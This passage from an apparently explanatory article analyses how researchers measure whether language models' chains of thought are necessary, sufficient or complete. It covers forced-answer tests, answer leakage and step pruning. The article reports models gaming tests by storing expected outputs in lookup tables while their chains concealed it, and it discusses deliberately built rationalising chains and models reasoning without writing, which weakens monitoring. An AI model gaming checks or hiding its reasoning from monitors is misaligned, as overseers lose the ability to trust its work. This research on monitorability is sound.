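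Writing the start of the reply for the model, as Bürger and colleagues did, deals with both errors. But a model trained to reason first may have been trained on few replies that open with the answer, so it may do worse than it could. Showing it examples of bare answers can help. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) puts the same worked examples into the prompt in both conditions, but removes their reasoning in the condition without a chain of thought.

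That study also used two other baselines, each applied to the same 50 chains per model and dataset, all of which had led to a correct answer. One replaced the chain with an ellipsis, and the other inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer. The fraction of answers that the ellipsis overturns directly estimates PN for that baseline, though with 50 chains the standard error can be up to 7 percentage points. The mistake may overturn many more answers than the ellipsis, because a corrupted chain can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly without any chain.

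### Working out an answer and justifying one

The forced-answer test bears on faithfulness because a model has to write out its reasoning to compute the answer on some tasks but not on others. When it can compute the answer internally, the chain may only rationalise it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues drew this distinction in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). According to Bürger and colleagues, they used it to explain why earlier experiments had caught models leaving important influences out of their chains, since those experiments used tasks that the models could do without a chain.

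Some tasks require writing because of how the models compute. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers produced at the current token and earlier ones, but not what higher layers produced. A result from the top of the stack can therefore reach the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then takes that token as input. If a calculation has more consecutive steps than fit into the stack, some of its intermediate results must pass through the text, though not always in a form that a reader would recognise. A large model may well be able to square 99 and do two additions in a single pass, but it can't do a calculation of several thousand consecutive steps that way.

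If p0 is close to zero, the model couldn't have given the answer before it wrote the chain, so the chain can't have begun as a justification of that answer. Bürger and colleagues use this argument to rule out rationalisation. The converse doesn't hold, because a model that can answer without a chain may still have followed the one it wrote, just as someone who could add two numbers mentally may take the total from a calculator. A low PN therefore means that the chain could be a rationalisation, but doesn't prove that it is.

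Researchers can also deliberately build a model whose chains are rationalisations. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) did this by adding the correct answer to each question and asking for plausible reasoning that led to it. The model trained on exactly the same chains as an ordinary comparison model, and only the prompts differed. It therefore learned to write the chains already knowing the answer, while the comparison model learned to write them before reaching it, and the wording of the training chains is no help in telling the two apart.

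Even a necessary chain can contain some rationalisation. Suppose a model can't compute 99² + 99 + 1 without first writing out the square. It writes the steps, reaches 9901, and then checks the result by computing 99 × 100 + 1. The model would fail if forced to answer before the chain, so the chain as a whole was necessary, but the model already had the answer when it wrote the check.

Bürger and colleagues forced the model to answer at 20 evenly spaced points along each chain to find where its answer settles. At each point, they closed the thinking block and added the same opening words as before. They counted the reasoning as needed up to the earliest point after which the most probable answer no longer changed, and they note that anything later may already be justification.

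*Reasoning Theater* (2026) made two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, answer in a single token, and had a third model read an unfinished chain of reasoning and predict which option the model that wrote it would choose. If the forced answer settles before a reader could predict it from the text, the model has computed its answer before its written reasoning reveals it.

A model may also need its written reasoning for only part of a problem. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis where the model has to convert laboratory values in writing but can account for the patient's age in a single pass. For this reason, they distinguish four levels of necessity.

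### How much models can do without writing

Models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this trend for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release. Their report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, examines the properties that make it possible to catch a model doing something undesirable, and concludes that many of them are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated. Written reasoning matters here because monitoring typically involves having one model review another's actions and reasoning text (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

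According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long a model took.

The jump is large, but Astra isn't necessarily doing 40 minutes' worth of a student's calculation without writing it down. A contest problem may take a long time because the right idea is hard to find, and the calculation that follows may be short. A model that finds the idea at once might have few consecutive steps left. The figures don't give p0 for any one question, but they suggest that for many problems between the 6-minute and 40-minute levels, a chain that was necessary for the earlier models may not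 be necessary for Astra.

Part of the cause seems to be pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does so, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), lower perplexity after pretraining and some changes to a model's architecture both improve reasoning without a chain. draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation across models between perplexity and reasoning without a chain.

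The correlation could partly reflect other things that change along with perplexity, such as model size, but that makes little difference to the forecast. Pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, so if developers keep lowering it in the ways they have so far, models will probably also get better at answering without written reasoning.

The role of architecture in Astra's result is disputed. draganover mentions a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends a token through some of its layers more than once. Looping would let a model take more consecutive steps before writing anything. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that OpenAI disputes the reporting, which came from the news site The Information. The company does say that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and that this was unintentional.

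### Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 90 per cent of the time with a chain and 1 per cent of the time without one. Its PN is at least 0.98. A stronger model answers the same question correctly 95 per cent of the time with a chain and 90 per cent without, so its PN is between 0.05 and 0.11. The two models may write the same chain, equally correct and clear, but it was necessary for nearly all of the first model's correct answers and at most about a tenth of the second's.

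A forced-answer result therefore doesn't carry over from one model to its successor. A developer might argue that a model can't carry out some harmful task without revealing it in writing, because the task is too hard to do without a chain. That argument may fail after an upgrade even if the chains look the same, so the developer would have to measure p0 again. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehavior requires long reasoning, but 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

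Users have some control over how much a model depends on its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons only briefly. The smaller model likely does more of its reasoning in the text, so a user can choose it and still get similar answers, although this uses more computation.

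## Whether the reasoning as a whole determines the answer

Forcing an answer shows what a model does without its chain, but not whether the chain, once written, determines the answer. Researchers who call a chain "sufficient" can mean three different things. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is how often the chain would produce the answer in runs that fail under the baseline. Informational sufficiency means that someone who has read the chain can tell what the answer will be. Completeness means that once the chain is known, the question adds no information about the answer.

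The single computation meets all three criteria. The text is the same in the recall case, so a reader can predict the answer from it just as well and gains nothing from also seeing the question. Only PS distinguishes the two cases, because it is undefined for a model that never fails without its chain.

### Rescuing answers that would have failed

Yu and colleagues define PS for a whole chain over cases in which the model gave a wrong answer with some other chain, possibly an empty one. They prove that PS is 1 exactly when the model is certain to answer correctly with the chain. The proof requires a baseline that sometimes gives a wrong answer, and it in effect assumes monotonicity. Without monotonicity, the equivalence does not hold. In the earlier worked case where the chain prevents the answer as often as possible, PS is 1 although the model gives the answer only 90 per cent of the time.

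In their experiments, Yu and colleagues set PS to 1 if the model answers correctly when given both the question and the chain, and to 0 if it doesn't. This is the same as accuracy, so it gives the chain credit for answers that the model could have got from the question alone. The recalling model would score 1 with its usual chain, and also with an irrelevant chain that it ignored.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models 100 medical calculation questions, once with each model's own chain and once with an empty one. GPT-OSS-20B got 43 per cent right with its chain and 45 per cent right without it. A tester who saw only the first figure would credit the chain with being sufficient on 43 questions, even though the model did at least as well overall without it. The two rates alone show only that PS is between 0 and 0.78.

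Counting only the cases where the model fails under the baseline removes this unearned credit, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A tester can always find a baseline that makes the recalling model fail. For example, if a corrupted chain ending at 9801 misleads the model and the original chain restores 9901, PS is 1. But the original chain only undid the effect of the corruption, and it made no difference compared with an empty chain.

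A chain that only states the answer can also have a high PS. If a tester gives "The answer is 9901" to the model that can't do the sum, the model will probably repeat the number, which again makes PS 1 even though the text contains no reasoning.

### Predicting the answer from the chain

The usual measure of informational sufficiency is H(A | C), the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of the answer A given the chain C. It is zero for a reader who is sure of the answer and two for a reader who finds four options equally likely. A chain that states the answer brings the entropy to zero or near zero, whatever else the chain contains. Researchers call this answer leakage.

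Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, measured how much leakage matters. They cut each reasoning chain from three stronger models into ten segments, then gave four weaker models the question with a growing number of segments and asked for an immediate answer. With the whole chain, the weaker models scored almost as well as the stronger ones. One test set was AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Among the AIME problems that the stronger model solved and the weaker one eventually got right, 94.5 per cent of first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the chain. A high score on this test is therefore very weak evidence about the quality of the derivation, since the answer alone might have worked as well.

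The earlier text was still useful to the weaker models, but they had to finish the reasoning in writing. When they could continue from the unfinished chain, 88 per cent of their first correct answers on AIME came before the chain had stated the answer.

The results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, show the other fault. On this test, 64.4 per cent of first correct forced answers came before any leakage. The weaker models already differed in accuracy before they were given any of the chain, and they kept roughly the same order as more segments were added. Much of the chain's apparent contribution was knowledge the models already had and could use with the question alone. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose solutions have many parts, 40.1 per cent of first correct forced answers came before the complete solution appeared. By the time the models got a puzzle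 right, however, the chain had already stated 83 per cent of the parts on average.

#### Rationalisations predict the answer too

A reader who reaches the end of a model's reasoning can predict the answer as reliably from a rationalisation as from a derivation. Showing a model the answer before it writes tends to make it state that answer early and argue towards it, according to *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Models trained on such chains also stated the correct answer early more often, doing so in the first fifth of their own reasoning on 45 to 49 per cent of mathematics problems, compared with about 36 per cent for models trained on chains written without sight of the answer.

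Ordinary chains contain some of this as well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models settled on an answer internally with when their chains stated it. In the most common mismatch, the chain continued after the model had settled on its answer. This later text helps a reader predict the answer, even if the model could have answered without it.

One improvement is to measure how much the chain helps a reader who already has the question. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, define the uplift from a chain as the accuracy of an ideal reader who has the question and the chain, minus the accuracy of one who has only the question. In the recall case, the uplift for predicting the answer is zero because the question already fixes the answer. But they point out that a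 post hoc explanation, or a chain containing excerpts of the output, can carry information that the question lacks. Suppose a model picks "yes" or "no" at random as the first word of its chain and spends the rest defending it. A reader could predict the verdict from the chain but not from the question alone, so the uplift would be positive.

#### Correcting for leakage

Researchers met this problem before chains of thought became common. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) uses a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answers, and measures how much explanations improve the predictions. It groups the explanations by whether the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, calculates the mean improvement in each group, and averages the two means. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and improve accuracy by 50 percentage points, while the other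 20 improve it by 10. The raw gain is 42 points and the adjusted gain is 30. A later method, *RORA* (2024), was a response to scores that remained inflated when a rationale just restated the answer or paraphrased the question and answer together.

A genuine derivation also ends with its answer, so leakage isn't necessarily a fault, and deleting the answer can remove part of the real reasoning. Pal and colleagues used another model to strip explicit statements of the answer from chains before passing them between models. Agreement among the five models on the medical questions still rose from 25 per cent with empty chains to as much as 66 per cent with a shared one, so the remaining reasoning clearly influenced their answers. Some of that agreement was on wrong answers. Stripping explicit statements also doesn't always hide the answer, since it is still obvious from a chain that stops at "9900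 + 1".

A chain can help predict an answer without revealing much about the model that gave it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), chains written by a Llama model improved a judge's predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain seems to come from information about the task, which would help predict any competent model's answers.

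### What the question adds

Completeness is the condition that the question affects the answer only by way of the chain. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, adopt it as their definition of faithfulness: the model's probabilities for each answer must be the same given the question and the chain as given the chain alone. In terms of information, this implies

I(P; A | C) = 0

where P stands for the prompt, which contains the question. The left side is a mutual information, the number of bits by which the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the chain.

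Completeness is easy to satisfy when it is calculated from transcripts. The prompt can't remove more uncertainty about the answer than the chain has left, so I(P; A | C) is never larger than H(A | C). A chain that states the answer leaves no uncertainty and is therefore complete. A chain that only restates the question is also complete, because it contains everything in the prompt. The model could then do the whole calculation internally, and I(P; A | C) would still be zero. If a model gives the same answer to every prompt, both quantities are zero even when its chains are gibberish. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes the related point that a chain has no mutual information with an output that never varies. A low H(A | C) therefore doesn't prove that the chain reduced uncertainty about the answer, since there may have been none to reduce.

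An experiment is a stricter test than a statistic. The tester keeps the chain for 99² + 99 + 1 but changes the question to 98² + 98 + 1. If the model now answers 9703, the answer to the new question, it has ignored the chain and taken the answer directly from the question. Wang and colleagues use this kind of test, replacing the question while keeping the chain fixed and checking whether the answer changes.

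#### Removing the question

The most thorough approach is to remove the question before the model answers. This is the nearest equivalent to DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency score for rationales. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) built this approach into training. The models wrote a chain of thought in response to the question, then had to answer from the chain of thought alone.

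Hiding the question reduced accuracy surprisingly little on some tasks. On grade-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached 57.1 per cent accuracy from the chain alone, against 63.3 per cent when the same kind of training left the question visible. On hard school science questions, it did slightly better without the question (79.9 against 78.6 per cent). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its accuracy fell from 68.7 to 55.5 per cent, so the chains for that test seem to have left out something the model could use.

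Viteri and colleagues concede that a model could in principle get around the restriction by working out the answer before writing and storing it in the chain, or by encoding the question there and solving it afterwards. They argue that hard problems and a penalty for unusual text make this unlikely in practice, and they found that other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, could use the chains. This finding is good evidence against a secret code, but not against a plainly stated answer, which GPT-2 could copy.

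Wang and colleagues also warn that forcing the chain alone to determine the answer from the start of training may produce chains that simply reveal the answer. They instead train the model with the question available, and block direct access to it only while the model generates its answer. They do this by masking attention, the mechanism by which the computation at one token draws on earlier tokens. The answer can still draw on the chain.

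Masking the question is a weaker test than removing it. The model computed its hidden states for the chain's tokens while it could see the question, so those states can hold information about the question that isn't in the text. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the chain, and found that masking gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores than removal. But for a reader who has only the text, information carried by the hidden states bypasses the chain.

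### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity together

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, combine several of these ideas. They require a faithful chain to be sufficient, meaning that H(A | C) is low; complete, meaning that I(P; A | C) is close to zero; and necessary, meaning that the answer depends causally on the chain. The first two properties describe what information the chain contains, while the third can only be established by changing the chain. Jia et al. call the three properties logically independent, which is slightly too strong, because a chain that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is also complete.

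They measure sufficiency with a separate reference model, q. Its entropy over the answer given the chain, H_q(A | C), indicates whether the chain is informative to an outside reader.

For the other two properties they use masking. They compare the model's normal distribution over answers, p(A | P, C), with its distribution when the answer can't draw directly on the prompt, p(A | C), or on the chain, p(A | P). The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

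direct effect = D( p(A | P, C) ∥ p(A | C) )

necessity = D( p(A | P, C) ∥ p(A | P) )

A faithful chain should have a small direct effect and a high necessity score.

A second pair of measures uses gradients, which show how much the model's loss on the answer would change if each token's representation changed slightly. Jia and colleagues add up the sizes of the gradients over the prompt and over the chain, and divide each sum by the total for the whole text. A large share for the prompt suggests reliance on the direct route, and a large share for the chain suggests dependence on the chain. The chain's text stays fixed, so the prompt's share includes information that reaches the answer through the chain's hidden states, which masking would not capture. But because the sums run over tokens, a longer chain might get a larger share just because it has more of them.

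#### The validation test

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset, with and without a hint. They kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and had four leading models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4 per cent of Qwen3-8B's cases and 54.3 per cent of DeepSeek's. They reasoned that a good measure of faithfulness should therefore rank Qwen3-8B higher.

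The entropy measure and both gradient measures ranked the two models correctly. The masking measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order, with a statistically significant difference. Blocking the chain changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's, even though Qwen3-8B's chains mentioned the hint more openly. Jia and colleagues conclude that the masking measure is somewhat biased and can't reliably show on its own which of two models is more faithful.

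The reversal might have occurred because Qwen3-8B could answer directly from the prompt when its chain was blocked. Jia and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only for a variant in which the test is run on the reference model. If the reference model can solve the task from the prompt, blocking the chain will change little, even when the original model did use its chain. Extending this explanation to Qwen3-8B's own score is conjecture. In every case in the sample, the hint had changed the model's answer to the hinted one, so a model cut off from its chain could copy that answer from the prompt. Suppose Qwen3-8B gives the hinted answer with probability 0.95 normally and 0.90 with the chain blocked, while DeepSeek's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.30. Treating every other answer as one alternative, the necessity scores would be about 0.02 and 0.96. Consistent with this explanation, Bürger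 and colleagues found that Qwen-3 models were much more likely to choose a hinted option without a chain than with one.

If the conjecture is right, the masking measure worked as intended. It measures whether the model needed its chain by comparing the model with a version that can't access the chain. The gradient measure concerns small changes to a chain that is still there, which is closer to measuring whether the model was following it. A model that could have copied the hint but followed its chain instead would score low on the masking measure and high on the gradient measure.

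Another possible explanation is that masking puts each model in a situation unlike any it saw in training, and the two models may react differently. The divergence is also unstable when a model is almost certain of its answer. On a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that the direct-effect score depended strongly and irregularly on how uncertain the answer was, so they treat the gradient measures as their main ones.

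The test is also rather weak. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. Each model was also judged on the questions where the hint had swayed it, and these may differ between the models. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) examined a similar problem, scoring only correct answers. On arithmetic problems, GLM-5.3 responded properly to an edit 7.4 percentage points more often among its correct answers than among all its answers. In their mathematical model, such filtering can reverse the ranking of two language models if some answers come by a direct route. Their formula for the size of the distortion holds for any filter, including the one Jia and colleagues used.

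Acknowledging a hint is also different from being complete. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied chains that never mentioned the hint behind the answer. They took the chain a model had written after being told that a Stanford professor thought a given option was the answer, and placed it after the original question without the hint. In three small models and three sets of questions, the chain alone still shifted the probability of the hinted answer, so part of the hint's influence had gone through the chain. A judge looking for an acknowledgement would mark such a chain as unfaithful, but that part of the influence doesn't violate completeness.

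#### Training against the direct route

Jia and colleagues also tried to weaken the direct route from prompt to answer during reinforcement learning, for example by blocking attention from the answer to the prompt, or by letting only the chain's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. In a code-repair task, models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. After ordinary training, their chains almost never revealed this. Three of the four modified methods made the chains reveal it much more often, although the models still cheated. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, a model trained with the method based on the chain's tokens followed wrong hints about as often as one trained ordinarily. When it did, its chain reflected the hint at least implicitly about 90 per cent of the time.

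## Necessity and sufficiency of single steps

A chain can be necessary as a whole even if most of its sentences don't affect the answer, so researchers have also tested steps one at a time. When testers delete a step, they have to decide what to do with the text that follows. Suppose a model writes 99² = 9801, then 9801 + 99 = 9900, then 9900 + 1 = 9901, and the tester deletes the first line. If the other lines stay, the number 9801 is still in the text, and the model will probably still give the same answer, even if it needed to write out the square. If the model rewrites everything after the deletion, it may square 99 again or switch to 99 × 100. If the tester removes the later lines and asks for an answer at once, the result depends on whether the model can finish the calculation without writing.

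Three methods for scoring steps each use a different one of these options. They also differ when a single step can produce the answer by itself: one method scores that step higher, one scores it lower, and one requires sufficiency only of the chain as a whole.

### Pruning a chain to its necessary steps

Yu and colleagues let the model rewrite the later text. Take a chain S that led to the correct answer y. The altered chain S′ keeps the steps before the one under test, puts a replacement in its place, and continues with whatever the model writes next. If A(S) is the answer the model gives with chain S, the step's probability of necessity is

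PN = P(A(S′) ≠ y | A(S) = y)

and its PNS is P(A(S) = y and A(S′) ≠ y). These are Tian and Pearl's definitions with the altered chain as the baseline.

Yu and colleagues then prove a lemma that makes PNS easy to estimate. If the original chain always leads to the correct answer,

PNS = 1 − P(A(S′) = y)

The same result follows from Tian and Pearl's bounds. When p1 is 1, the lower bound p1 − p0 and the upper bound 1 − p0 are equal. This requires no separate assumption of monotonicity, because a chain that never fails can't prevent an answer. PN also equals PNS, since PN is PNS divided by p1. A tester therefore only needs to generate altered chains and count how many still succeed.

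The lemma requires that a chain always succeed, but the algorithm checks this with a single run, and at ordinary temperatures one success is weak evidence for it. If the chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the altered chains 60 per cent, the lemma gives a PNS of 0.4, the top of the true range of 0.3 to 0.4.

The algorithm also treats one success as a PS of 1, relying on the proof that in effect assumes monotonicity, meaning that a chain never does harm. This assumption fits poorly with one of the paper's reasons for pruning, that excessive reasoning can make a model perform worse.

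#### How the algorithm works

The algorithm receives the question, a chain and the correct answer. It runs the chain and stops if the answer is wrong. Otherwise, for each step in order, it removes the step's content and everything that depends on it, then has a "rollout" model continue the solution several times. The new text must differ in meaning from the old. A validation model rates each continuation. The step's score is 1 minus the average rating, and the algorithm keeps the step only if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

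The score differs slightly from the quantity in the lemma, which counts correct answers, because the validation model's rating also depends on whether the continuation is coherent and logically sound. Suppose five continuations all reach 9901, but the validation model rates each 0.6 because the working is disjointed. The step then scores 0.4, although the answer never changed.

The replacement step also differs from the one in the definition. Yu and colleagues define it as an incorrect or corrupted version of the original step, but their prompts ask the rollout model to continue solving the problem and, in one variant, to avoid the meaning of the deleted step. A model that has to avoid squaring 99 can write 99 × 100 instead and still reach 9901. The squaring step would then score near zero and drop out of the chain, even if the model had relied on it the first time. With this baseline, a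 low score means that the rollout model could find another way to the answer.

In one set of experiments, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the original reasoning and a different model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the continuations. A step could therefore count as unnecessary for QwQ because Qwen-2.5 didn't need it.

The method can't explain mistakes because its target is the correct answer. If a model squares correctly but then makes an error and answers 9891, the algorithm stops at the first check, without identifying which steps led to 9891.

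#### What pruning achieved

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, pruning cut Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's chains from an average of 113.8 tokens to 26.6, and from 8.1 steps to 2.0. Accuracy rose from 90.0 to 97.0 per cent. On AIME, a contest with much harder problems, the same model's chains barely shrank, from 531.3 tokens to 522.7. DeepSeek-R1 writes much longer chains, and pruning cut its steps by more than half even on AIME, from 157.8 to 68.3.

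Pruning alone can't explain the rise in accuracy. The algorithm prunes only chains that already lead to the correct answer, and those chains make up the initial 90 per cent. If both percentages cover the same questions, the other 7 points must come from questions on which the first chain failed. Yu and colleagues mention improving a chain's sufficiency before pruning it, but the algorithm as printed contains no step that repairs a failing chain. Any such repair could also be checked against the correct answer, which a model in ordinary use doesn't have.

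They also report that, on samples of 15 problems, the average PNS of the remaining steps went up. Much of that increase is automatic, because removing the lowest scores raises the average.

The better evidence for the pruned chains comes from using them as examples for new questions. When Yu and colleagues put them in the prompt, DeepSeek-V3 used 52.2 tokens per GSM8K problem, compared with 157.3 after ordinary examples, and its accuracy rose from 97.6 to 99.9 per cent. They also told the model to leave out redundant steps, which may account for some of the drop in tokens. On MATH-500, a set of intermediate problems, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct did slightly worse with the pruned examples than with ordinary ones (81.2 against 84.0 per cent).

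They then trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned chains and, for comparison, on the unpruned versions of the same chains. These were the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | After training on unpruned chains | After training on pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4% (1,442 tokens) | 81.6% (1,457 tokens) | 78.2% (912 tokens) |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 84.6% (1,325 tokens) | 82.8% (1,446 tokens) | 91.7% (1,041 tokens) |
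| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8% (1,744 tokens) | 59.8% (2,043 tokens) | 86.7% (1,031 tokens) |

Training on pruned chains shortened the answers of all three models, but its effect on accuracy varied. The first model improved more when trained on the unpruned chains. Phi-4 was much more accurate after training on pruned chains than on unpruned ones, mainly because the unpruned chains lowered its accuracy so much. On the 2025 AIME problems, training on pruned chains left the accuracy of all three models unchanged and again made their reasoning much shorter.

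The method finds shorter chains that work, and models can learn from them. Yu and colleagues also call the pruned chains faithful, but that doesn't follow, because a model may have used a removed step even if it could have answered without it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, make this objection to pruning methods in general.

### Counting sufficiency against a step

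The choice of edit can by itself change how an explanation scores. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) scored explanations from seven language models on four tasks, once by deleting text and once by replacing it with retrieved text. The two sets of scores differed by up to 44 percentage points. They also compared each explanation with random ones of the same size to see what chance would produce.

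Their later *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* scores the steps of a chain using deletion alone, with no random comparison in the score. The method needs only ordinary paid access to a model, at one to two dollars per model and task, so it can cover commercial systems whose internal workings aren't public. The researchers split each chain into sentences and ran two kinds of test on every sentence. To test necessity, they deleted the sentence, showed the model the question and the rest of the chain, and asked for the answer. To test sufficiency, they showed it the question and that one sentence. Necessity is the fraction of deletions that change the model's original answer, right or wrong. Sufficiency is the fraction of sentences that bring the original answer back. The overall score is

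score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If a chain has six steps, deleting either of two steps changes the answer, and one step recovers it alone, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or 0.28. A chain gets the maximum of 1 when the model needs every step and no step is enough by itself. The reasoning behind the minus sign is that a model that reaches its answer from any one sentence can't be combining them.

The researchers tested 16 models on up to six tasks. These are some of the results for GSM8K and for labeling film reviews as positive or negative. Necessity and sufficiency are percentages.

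| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Reviews: score | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency | GSM8K: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.000 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 0.013 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 0.005 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 0.034 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 0.001 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 0.146 | 28.4 | 70.5 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 0.214 | 92.5 | 6.7 | 0.863 |
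| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 0.869 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 0.860 |

The paper sorts these results into three modes, based on step necessity and the accuracy gained from having a chain. Reasoning is "genuine" if the chain adds more than 20 percentage points and deleting a step changes the answer more than 20 per cent of the time. It is "scaffolding" if the chain helps that much but single steps rarely matter, and "decorative" if neither condition holds. Of 22 pairings of a model with a task, seven were genuine, six scaffolding and nine decorative. In no pairing did steps matter without the chain helping, which the researchers take as support for the scheme. They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning, because o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models were trained this way and scored highest.

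#### A 94-point gain from steps that don't matter

Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K is the most striking example of scaffolding. It answered 96 per cent of the problems correctly with a chain and 2 per cent without one, yet deleting a step changed its answer only about 1 per cent of the time. According to the paper, the structure of the chain helps but the content of particular steps doesn't, and redundancy is unlikely to explain such low necessity.

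A simpler explanation for the 1 per cent is that the later steps stay in place after a deletion, and they usually repeat the earlier results. In one of the paper's medical examples, the last step includes the answer. When the conclusion is still in the chain, deleting an earlier step is unlikely to change the model's answer. That step may still have mattered when the model first wrote the chain.

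The 94-point gain is doubtful too. In the sufficiency test, Kimi saw the problem and one sentence of its reasoning, and gave its original answer 91 per cent of the time. A single sentence from any point in the chain is unlikely to raise a model's score from 2 per cent to around 90. More likely, Kimi often failed to give a usable answer when asked for the answer alone, as its score of 3 per cent on the two-way sentiment task also suggests. If Kimi can solve most of these problems without a chain, its reasoning on them could be classed as "decorative".

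#### Missing answers

Missing answers may also explain the best scores. Given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini recovered its original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time, whereas random guessing would recover it half the time. The model should also have found it easy to ignore the sentence and judge the review directly. The missing steps cannot have misled it that badly, because it would have to identify the right label reliably to give the opposite one 98 per cent of the time. The GSM8K figure of 1.7 per cent is equally strange, because the model could see the whole problem.

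Most of these tests must have ended without a readable answer. The paper describes how its software picks an answer out of a reply, for example by taking the last number or the last sentiment word, but not how it counts a reply that has no answer. If such a reply counts as different from the original, it raises necessity and lowers sufficiency. Both changes raise the score, so a model that returned nothing in every test would get a perfect score of 1.

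There are at least two possible reasons o4-mini returned nothing. It may have reached a limit on output length during its hidden reasoning, before it wrote a visible answer. The hosting service's content filter could also be the cause. In a separate experiment, the researchers moved o4-mini from reviews to mathematics to avoid that filter.

The same problem may affect other models. Suppose a fraction f of all tests produces no readable answer and the model otherwise always repeats its original one. Necessity is then f, sufficiency is 1 − f, and the score is f². MiniMax-M2.5's results on GSM8K fit this pattern. Deleting one step changed its answer 28.4 per cent of the time, and deleting all but one changed it 29.5 per cent of the time, although its chains averaged almost twelve steps. Deleting that many more steps should change the answer far more often. The figures could mean that every step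 mattered on some problems and none on the rest, but unreadable answers on a little under 30 per cent of the tests would produce the same result.

An early version of the paper's software misread replies on a news-classification task, and gave Claude Opus an accuracy of 27 per cent and a necessity of 73 per cent. After a correction, accuracy was 86 per cent and necessity 3.5 per cent. The error had made a "decorative" model look "genuine". On the same task, which has four categories to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro still has an accuracy of 36 per cent and a necessity of 76 per cent. The researchers attribute this to real mistakes by the model, but misread replies would produce the same pattern.

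The low necessity figures are more reliable, since missing answers can only raise them. GPT-5.4 clearly returned its original verdict on the reviews after nearly every deletion. The claim about reinforcement learning is much less reliable, because models trained to reason at length before replying are also the most likely to return no short answer.

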